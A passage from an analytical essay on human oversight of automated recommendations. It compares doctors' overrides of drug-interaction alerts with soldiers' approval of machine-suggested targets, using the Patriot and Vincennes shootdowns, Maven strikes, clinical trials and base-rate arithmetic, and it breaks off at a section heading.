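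The Tornado crew decided to shoot at what it took for a missile, but the tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not intend to shoot at all. The F/A-18 case is therefore weak evidence that people readily approve a machine's recommendations, though it is good evidence that a supervisor can lose track of what the machine will do next. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody did so in this case. An Army board found that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a formal reprimand for the director. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the finding to hindsight bias.

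The official findings on the crews are hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that, in both shootdowns, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that military investigators traced the Navy jet's shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, though the published summary did not identify which ones. Both accounts could be true if training had drifted from the written procedures, but the public summary has too little detail to tell.

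### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine how Patriot crews had performed. He wanted to know how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment when their job was nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes two main findings. One, which he calls undisciplined automation, was that designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch the system and step in when it was wrong, without thinking enough about whether people can do that well. The other was automation misuse, in which crews trusted the system more than it deserved. His team was careful not to blame the crews too much, and traced their mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

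According to Hawley's later account, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could accept a high risk of shooting at the wrong object. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where tracks were more ambiguous and mistakes more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode.

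That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the war. It kept relying on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and the experience it expected of them. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

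He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials would insist they had met the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. If so, the operators were giving only nominal approval.

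Hawley had predicted trouble for a decade, which gave him some stake in this explanation, but other investigators found much the same thing. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It called for more operator involvement and control. However, it listed Patriot's automation after failures of aircraft identification and poor links between radar systems, and warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

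Automation bias only partly explains why a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. The crew relied too much on a faulty classification, but it had one minute to decide and hardly any evidence that the classification was wrong. Most of the unwarranted trust was the Army's, since it chose the settings and the training.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Accounts of Patriot's record in 2003 differ in what they count. The Defense Science Board reported nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful, and two firings at allied aircraft. That makes 11 engagements, the same total Hawley gave in 2011. In 2017 he described all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which cannot be right, because the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado thought it was shooting at an anti-radiation missile.

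By late April 2003, US Central Command had not announced how many interceptors had been launched, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not include the number either, and the full report is classified.

Patriot's two mistakes in 11 engagements (18%) cannot be compared with the 79.8% pooled override rate for drug-interaction alerts, because the 18% covers only cases in which Patriot fired. Calculating an override rate would require knowing how many times Patriot classified something as a threat and the crew refused to shoot. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The public summary does not include how many of those aircraft the software misclassified, or how many of its mistakes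 the crews caught.

The one published count of Patriot holding fire comes from a Central Command spokesperson, who told Arms Control Today that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were expected to land. Patriot is meant not to fire at a missile that will fall in empty desert, so these six decisions probably followed the system's own predictions and are not evidence that anyone overrode it.

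### Maven and the war against Iran

Most public information about the Maven Smart System concerns its speed and scale, including the time savings described earlier. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

Those figures are compatible with almost any override rate. Analysts could have approved thousands of targets after discarding ten times as many, or after discarding hardly any. A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that assurance does not indicate how often the human disagrees with the software.

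It is hard even to tell whether Maven contributed to a particular strike. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that American forces have used Maven in Iraq and Syria since December 2017 and that the number of strikes it aided there remains classified. Without that number, researchers cannot compare strikes that used the software with those that did not.

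Officials have occasionally disclosed that software helped to identify targets. After a set of American strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had done so. Airwars describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. Moore told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore's statement does not establish that the software was wrong about the site where al-Rawi was hit, or that an analyst approved the site without checking.

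In another case, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

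By Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge that the people inside were a threat. The public account does not settle whether Maven had labelled them as fighters, in which case the commander followed a bad recommendation, or had only drawn attention to the vehicle, in which case the error was the commander's own.

Shabibi mainly analyzes Somalia, where Maven also arrived in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. The official who led its introduction told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased when Maven was introduced, and that there is no evidence the software reduced it.

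The second finding is the safer one. It casts doubt on the promise that AI makes targeting more precise, and it holds even if Maven caused no deaths. To blame the increase on Maven, a researcher would need to know which strikes it aided and rule out other changes in the campaign, such as more frequent attacks or looser rules for approving them. Even then, the researcher could not tell from civilian harm figures whether the recommendations were worse or the review was weaker, because a wrongful strike looks the same from the ground whether an analyst studied the target for an hour or approved it at a glance.

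## Does it matter whether the machine objects or proposes?

Part of the contrast between the two fields probably comes from whether the machine objects to an action or proposes one. When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the patient gets the drug, and when an analyst accepts a proposed target, the strike moves a step closer. Both have let an action continue, and both have probably chosen the response that takes less effort.

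| Machine's output | The person follows it | The person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (drug-interaction alert) | The action stops or changes: the doctor cancels or alters the order | The action goes ahead: the patient gets both drugs |
| Recommendation (suggested target) | The action goes ahead: the target passes to the commander | The action stops: the analyst removes the target from the list |

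Override rates are a misleading way to compare the two fields, because overriding a drug alert lets the action go ahead, while overriding a suggested target stops it. If a targeting cell approved 80 of every 100 suggested targets, its override rate would be 20%, compared with a pooled rate of about 80% for drug-interaction alerts. Yet the action would go ahead about 80 times in 100 in both settings.

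The table leaves out later steps, such as a doctor monitoring the patient or a commander rejecting an approved target.

### How much of the argument is inference

The claim about effort has some direct support in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article for people who work on patient safety. It draws on research in which people tended to choose the option that required the least mental effort. Complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure probably strengthen this tendency. As a result, according to PSQH, people often let technology determine what they do.

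PSQH uses the tendency to explain why people go along with machines. Applying it to doctors who ignore alerts is an inference, but a plausible one, because stopping to reconsider is more work than dismissing an alert. Approving a target is probably easier than refusing one, since a refusal may require a reason, but the secrecy around military interfaces makes this hard to confirm.

Overriding an alert and approving a target may both be the easy response, but they need not have the same cause. The doctor chose the drug and usually had a reason for it before the alert appeared, so an override could reflect a considered judgement. The analyst may know nothing about the person the software identified, and so may have no judgement of their own to compare with the software's output.

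A rival explanation is that doctors distrust software and soldiers trust it. If doctors distrust software in general, they should also resist bad recommendations from software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment, but if it matters whether the software objects or proposes, they should often accept those recommendations.

### Doctors and wrong recommendations

Recent experiments suggest that doctors do often accept a machine's proposals. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 259 clinicians to one of two versions of an AI tool, one that always gave a prediction and one that could abstain. Clinicians working alone made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and was 55% with the version that could abstain. The fall from 62% to 50% was statistically significant, but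 its size is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide (47% to 75% alone, 36% to 65% with inaccurate AI).

Training may not prevent such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in which physicians with AI training could choose to consult a language model's advice. The advice contained errors for only one of the two groups. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower in the other. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis.

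Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the harm from errors in that advice. AI-Rx mistakenly presents this as the harm from using AI. Physicians with no AI might have done better or worse than either group.

A physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, compared simulated consultations in which physicians could see an AI system's suggestions with ones in which the suggestions were hidden. Some suggestions were wrong, though nobody had planted the errors. Physicians matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not.

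The difference was not statistically significant. Many of the matches were probably cases that were hard for both physicians and software. The same doubt applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Harder cases could explain part of that gap if the software tended to err on them.

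Planting the errors reduces this problem, because the researchers choose which cases get a wrong suggestion. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did this and found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

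The effect may have little to do with machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a paper that mainly tests AI agents, reports that inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

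Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. In 0.6% of observations, they were less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But these percentages are of all observations, including those where the AI was right. If software is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors copy every error, the harm appears in only 1% of observations.

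*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found an automation bias rate of about 7%, and that AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though the study had few cases to judge this from. The resulting mistakes did seem to be more severe under time pressure.

Doctors can also notice bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong advice often reduced performance, but that people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts were less likely to follow it.

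In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from a medical language model called AMIE. The trial found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations. This is encouraging, but a count based on cardiologists' reports could leave out errors they missed.

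A general distrust of software therefore probably doesn't explain why clinicians dismiss drug alerts. These experiments also differed from prescribing in their tasks and participants, so it is harder to tell how much the form of the output matters. A better test would give the same doctors the same information, once as a warning and once as a recommendation, but none of these studies did that.

### Errors that trigger no alert

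A drug order also goes ahead after an error of omission, in which the software raises no alert and the doctor misses the danger. A doctor could dismiss most alerts and still rely on the software to catch anything serious.

The nearest evidence comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on an image. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, earlier research found that incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified unaided. A set of prompts can be incorrect because the software marked a harmless area or left a cancer unmarked, and an unmarked cancer resembles a missing drug alert.

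*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports that letting the AI abstain reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was present. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, though this is a guess. Neither result is about prescribing, where the doctor starts with a drug in mind and has no image to search.

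In the UCSF overdose, the doctor's disregard for a warning and the nurse's trust in the scanner both let the order continue.

### What Aegis showed on the Vincennes

In weapons, the roles would be swapped if a machine objected to firing and the crew fired anyway. The usual example is USS Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 and the crew rejected the identification. If so, the crew overrode something like a warning and went ahead, as clinicians do with most drug alerts.

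The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately, recording a steady climb to 13,500 feet. The only identification replies it recorded were Mode III, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too. The inquiry does not support the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner. A crew member labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as the aircraft crossed the coast.

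Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was following. He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter.

The crew decided the airliner was an F-14 after misreading a separate indicator. An operator saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track, but the indicator was still querying the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport it had left. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

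Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a crew member checked the published schedule for a civilian flight and found no match. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late.

The crew then got the aircraft's altitude wrong. The large screens in front of Captain Rogers, the commanding officer, could not display altitude in real time, so the correct figure appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles. One operator, convinced he was tracking an F-14, kept reporting that it was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. He later testified that the data had meant nothing to him and that he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

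Fogarty concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the ship's combat system alone. This finding is the best support for Kahn's account, since the system held accurate data that the crew failed to use. But the system displayed no objection to firing, so the crew had no warning to dismiss. The case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because little suggests that the crew understood the correct output and rejected it.

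The American military was investigating its own crew, and a clear civilian identification would have made the crew look worse. Still, the inquiry published plenty of evidence that reflected badly on them.

The clearest objection came from a crew member who noticed that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the report, and the engagement continued.

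A prominent altitude warning might have changed the outcome, but the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the decision. He argued that the aircraft could have attacked from its true height and that the captain had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise". The captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

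By then, firing had arguably become the default. The crew had told their superiors that they would engage at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. In a hospital, too, an order goes ahead unless something changes the doctor's mind. This comparison is an inference that the inquiry did not make, and it has limits. When the adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, the captain refused because the ship had detected no matching electronic emissions. He waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, so the missing sensor data delayed the decision, but only by a minute or two.

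A more direct test would be to examine how targeting staff respond when software warns that civilians are present or that a site is on a no-strike list, a register of places that forces must not attack. If people mostly let planned actions continue, staff should dismiss many of these warnings while approving most suggested targets. The accounts of Lavender, Patriot and Maven discussed earlier do not include counts of these warnings or the responses to them, so they cannot be used to test this prediction.

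### What the argument leaves unexplained

People often refuse recommendations. In the New York study of alert fatigue, clinicians accepted only a minority of reminders about recommended care. A reminder proposes an action, as a suggested target does, but accepting it creates extra work and ignoring it takes almost none. These refusals count against a simple rule that people reject warnings and accept recommendations, but they fit the narrower claim that people tend to choose whichever response takes less effort.

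However, effort does not fully explain that study's results, because the same clinicians accepted drug alerts far less often than reminders, although ignoring a reminder is about as easy as dismissing an alert. Override rates for interaction alerts also vary widely between studies. These alerts all warn against an order, so the difference between warnings and recommendations cannot explain the variation.

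Doctors sometimes heed objections, too. At the Leuven hospital, prescribers overrode most of the very severe alerts but accepted most of the recommendations pharmacists made after reviewing those overrides. Both the alerts and the recommendations were objections to drugs the doctors had already ordered. But the pharmacists objected to only a small share of the overrides, so their objections were much more likely to matter. Doctors may also find a colleague harder to ignore than a pop-up.

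*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found both over-reliance and under-reliance among clinicians. Ten of its 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported that clinicians had little trust in the software and dismissed its alerts. In some studies, trust fell sharply after people saw the software make an error, even when its overall performance was within the expected range. Seeing a system make mistakes may therefore affect how clinicians respond to both its warnings and its recommendations.

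## Can error rates explain the difference?

Error rates can explain much of why clinicians override drug alerts and why analysts might approve most suggested targets, but not why the targets would get less scrutiny. A reviewer with the same time, information and concern about mistakes in both jobs would usually have more reason to check the targets than the alerts.

### How often an alert is correct

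The positive predictive value of an alert system is the share of its alerts that are correct. It depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful orders that trigger an alert.
- Specificity is the share of harmless orders that do not trigger one.
- The base rate is the share of all orders that are harmful.

Multiplying the sensitivity by the base rate gives the share of all orders that are harmful and trigger an alert. Multiplying (1 − specificity) by (1 − base rate) gives the share that are harmless and trigger an alert anyway. The positive predictive value is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

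Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors place 10,000 orders, 50 of which would harm the patient. The software flags 90% of the harmful orders and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless orders | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
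| All orders | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts, about 4%, are correct. The software classifies nine in ten orders correctly, but harmless orders are so common that false alerts on a tenth of them far outnumber the correct alerts. Catching all 50 harmful orders would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 5%. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to about 100 and bring the share to about 31%.

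Figures from a real hospital are fairly close to the invented one. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) covers medication alerts for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The software produced 1,799 alerts, even though the hospital had already switched off 12 of its 19 kinds of check. Pharmacists reviewed 647 of the alerts, including all those graded severe, and judged 105 to be both medically sound and relevant to the patient. That is 16% of the alerts they reviewed and 5.8% of the total. The true share for all alerts is probably between the two, because some of the milder alerts that nobody reviewed may also have been relevant.

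The pharmacists' test of relevance was fairly strict. Candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs that lower blood pressure, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level. The pharmacists counted an alert about this pair as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. But potassium can still rise after a normal result, so another team might have counted more of the alerts as correct.

Drug-allergy alerts seem to have a similar problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 of them from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9%. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before. For about half of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that many of these patients could tolerate it.

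False alarms do not fully explain the overrides. Prescribers overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having taken the drug, almost the same rate as for other patients. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. If prescribers had been sorting true alerts from false ones, these rates should have been lower. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect the alerts and select a meaningless reason to get past them.

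### Responding without a check

A low positive predictive value can still justify a habit of overriding. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for how strong a person's own evidence should be before they respond to a possible danger. In words, it is:

Evidence needed = (chance of no danger ÷ chance of danger) × (cost of responding needlessly ÷ cost of missing a real danger)

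The strength of evidence here is how likely the evidence is to appear when the danger is real, divided by how likely it is to appear when the danger is not. A strength of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely to appear when the danger is real. An alert's positive predictive value is the chance that the danger is real once the alert has appeared.

For the invented drug alert, the odds against danger are 995 to 45, or about 22 to 1. If the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, the doctor would need further evidence before changing the order, and that evidence would have to be about 22 times as likely to appear with a harmful order as with a harmless one. Without it, overriding the alert is the better choice. But if missing a harmful order is more than about 22 times as bad as changing a harmless one, the doctor should change the order on the alert alone.

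Suppose that 90% of a targeting program's recommendations are correct. The odds that a given target is right are 9 to 1, so an analyst would need evidence with a strength of 9 to reject it, again if the two mistakes were equally bad. An analyst with no information of their own would do better to approve most of the list. But if a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as losing a genuine target, the analyst should reject every recommendation that nobody has checked.

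Error rates can therefore lead doctors to override most alerts and analysts to approve most targets, even if both groups reason in the same way. This explanation covers only decisions made when no further information is available, but a reviewer can also stop and look for more.

### When checking pays

A check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

- q is the chance that going ahead is a mistake.
- d is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake.
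- L is the loss from the mistake, as the reviewer feels it.
- c is the cost of checking, in the same units as L.

Suppose checking an alert takes a doctor five minutes and reveals half of the mistakes, and the doctor regards a harmful order as being as bad as 600 lost minutes. With q at 4.3%, the expected benefit is 0.043 × 0.5 × 600, or about 13 minutes, so the check is worthwhile. If the doctor regarded a harmful order as only as bad as 200 lost minutes, the benefit would be about 4 minutes and the check would not be worth the time, though the danger to the patient would be the same.

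The rule treats a check as all or nothing, whereas real reviewers can choose how long to look. Lijo (2026) analyses that choice in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on how much time AI assistance saves. The longer a reviewer searches, the less each extra minute is likely to reveal, so the reviewer should stop at some point. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Searching then saves time on average only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the machine's outputs are wrong.

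The value of q depends on whether the machine gives warnings or recommendations. Going ahead after a warning is a mistake when the warning is correct, so q is the positive predictive value, about 4% in the invented hospital. Going ahead with a recommendation is a mistake when the recommendation is wrong, so if 90% of recommendations are correct, q is 10%, the same as the reported error rate for Lavender. For Patriot in 2003, q would be 18%, the rate of mistaken engagements, which Hawley's Army report called unacceptable.

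If d, L and c are the same for alerts and targets, a reviewer who finds it worthwhile to check the alerts should therefore also check the targets. Checking only the alerts is worthwhile only if d × L ÷ c for a target is less than about 43% of its value for an alert. That could happen if the analyst has little independent information to check against, feels less of the loss from a mistake, or has less time.

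One objection is that reviewers act on what they believe about the machine. An analyst who thought the recommendations were 98% accurate would put q at 2% and could reasonably give a target less attention than a doctor gives an alert. This might apply to Patriot crews, whom the Army trained to trust the system. It explains Lavender less well, because the officers reportedly knew about the 10% error rate.

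We also don't know whether targets get less scrutiny than drug alerts, because nobody has measured the two in comparable terms. A doctor can dismiss an alert in much less than the 20 seconds that one of the Israeli officers described spending on a target. But the doctor has usually thought about the patient before the alert appears, while those 20 seconds may have been the only time anyone considered the target.

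### When the base rate changes

Even a target classifier with very low error rates can produce recommendations that are mostly wrong. Suppose an air-defence system recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 0.5% of aircraft for missiles. The table shows, for 100,000 tracks, how the accuracy of its missile identifications depends on the ratio of missiles to aircraft. The classifier's error rates are invented, but the last row uses the approximate ratio of missile attacks to aircraft sorties in Iraq in 2003.

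| Share of tracks that are missiles | Missiles labelled "missile" | Aircraft labelled "missile" | "Missile" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 49,500 | 250 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 500 | 198 | 499 | 28% |
| About 1 in 4,500 | 22 | 500 | 4% |

The classifier distinguishes missiles from aircraft equally well in all three rows, and the label on the operator's screen looks the same. But an operator who fires at everything labeled a missile is almost always right in the first row and almost always wrong in the last. A crew that learned to trust the label in exercises with many simulated missiles would have no obvious reason to stop trusting it in a war where real missiles were rare.

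Something like this happened to Patriot. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army deployed the batteries expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required them to operate with a good deal of autonomy. In the first 30 days of the war, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter and 41,000 allied aircraft sorties.

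The last row of the table assumes one track per sortie. On that assumption, the invented classifier would have labelled about 200 aircraft as missiles, while Patriot crews fired at two allied aircraft. The real system may have made fewer mistakes, or the crews may have caught some of them. The row can't be used to estimate Patriot's accuracy, because many of those aircraft never came near a battery and others would have appeared on several radars.

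Brookings reports that the Army now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The change should protect an aircraft that the system recognises as an aircraft, but it offers less protection to one that the system labels as an anti-radiation missile, which is how the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen.

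### Compliance and reliance

A reviewer can respond sensibly when a machine gives a signal and still be wrong to assume that all is well when it gives none. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning system gives a signal, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, illustrates this with a smoke detector. People comply with it when they leave the building because it sounds, and rely on it when they stay inside because it is quiet.

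False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that a signal may mean nothing, while misses reduce reliance because people learn that danger can be present when the machine is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) described this pattern in simulated drone flights, and a recent experiment found it again.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani's slides on the experiment describe four versions of the aid. One was always right. The other three were right 70% of the time and made false alarms, misses or a mixture of the two. Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions than with the one that tended to raise false alarms, but they relied more on the latter.

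The researchers had made false alarms and misses equally noticeable, and participants' trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. People can evidently distrust two machines equally and still respond to them differently. Surveying doctors or soldiers about whether they trust their software would therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. Yamani considers error rates near 30% unrealistically high, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

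An override rate for drug alerts measures only compliance, not how much doctors rely on the absence of an alert. In the invented hospital, a doctor who assumed that every order without an alert was safe would be right for 8,955 of the 8,960 such orders, and would rarely have reason to question the assumption.

The Erlangen study suggests that the absence of an alert can be less reassuring than that. The hospital's pharmacists intervened 244 times to correct or improve drug treatment, and 158 of those interventions (65%) did not come from an alert. Some probably concerned problems that the software was never meant to detect, or for which the hospital had switched off the checks. A doctor who assumed that no alert meant a pharmacist would find nothing to change would still have been wrong for many patients.

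When software suggests a list of targets, analysts show compliance by approving a name and reliance by assuming that people and objects missing from the list are not targets. False positives should make analysts comply less, but only if the analysts find out about the errors. If a strike kills a wrongly named person and nobody investigates, the analysts who approved the name don't learn that the software made a mistake.

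Designers often accept more false alarms to reduce misses. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that automated target recognition software, which in their case looks for sea mines in sonar images, uses a low threshold to reduce the risk of missing a mine. Its operators may have to reject many false marks, much as doctors override drug alerts. High approval is therefore unlikely to be common to all military software, because the balance between false alarms and misses depends on where designers set the threshold.

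A low alert threshold may be worth the attention it takes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports an experiment in which student pilots used a traffic alert. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better on a tracking task that stood in for flying the aircraft. The study concluded that a higher rate of false alerts could be justified because missed conflicts seemed to be harmful.

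### Rare errors in accurate machines

A careful reviewer will spend less time checking a machine that is rarely wrong, and so may catch a smaller share of its errors.

Lijo's model gives a sense of how large this effect could be. With the costs in his example, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and chooses the best amount of checking behaves as follows, for 10,000 outputs:

| Machine's error rate | Errors made | Errors missed by the reviewer | Share caught |
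|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 85 | About 92% |
| 2% | 200 | 85 | About 58% |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | None |

The reviewer misses the same number of errors when the machine's error rate is 1% as when it is 10%, because less checking cancels out the machine's improvement. Below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time, and every error gets through. So a reviewer who catches almost nothing could be making good use of their time if the machine is accurate enough. The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly a search turns up errors. His broader result, that a person who expects fewer errors will check no more and let through at least as many, doesn't depend on those assumptions.

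In the same example, overestimating the machine loses more time than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task, as long as the true rate is above 8.5%. But the extra errors take more time than that later, so the overall loss is about 34 minutes per task. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, which is a reason to err towards too much checking when the true error rate is uncertain.

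Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment involved one AI model working to explicit costs, so it is not direct evidence about people.

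The human evidence is less direct. In the drone experiment, participants' trust grew over time only with the aid that made no errors. If that aid had then failed, it would have done so when participants trusted it most, but the study did not test whether they would have noticed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, argues that as an agent improves, a user's checks matter less for catching errors and more for preventing complacency.

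People can also give an accurate machine too little weight. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into two groups that differed in average length, with an aid that suggested an answer. Students with an easier version of the task used the aid less. Those with the harder version and the more accurate aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. But these students saw after every trial whether they had been right, so they had many chances to learn how reliable the aid's suggestions were.

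## What do reviewers know, and who pays for their mistakes?

A doctor who gets a drug alert usually knows more about the case than an analyst looking at a suggested target. The doctor is also more likely to learn how the case turned out and is probably more exposed to blame for a mistake. Under the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, these differences could justify a careful check for the doctor but not for the analyst. The evidence is best on what reviewers know. The feedback and consequences they face are well described, but hardly anyone has measured how these affect decisions.

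### What the clinician knows

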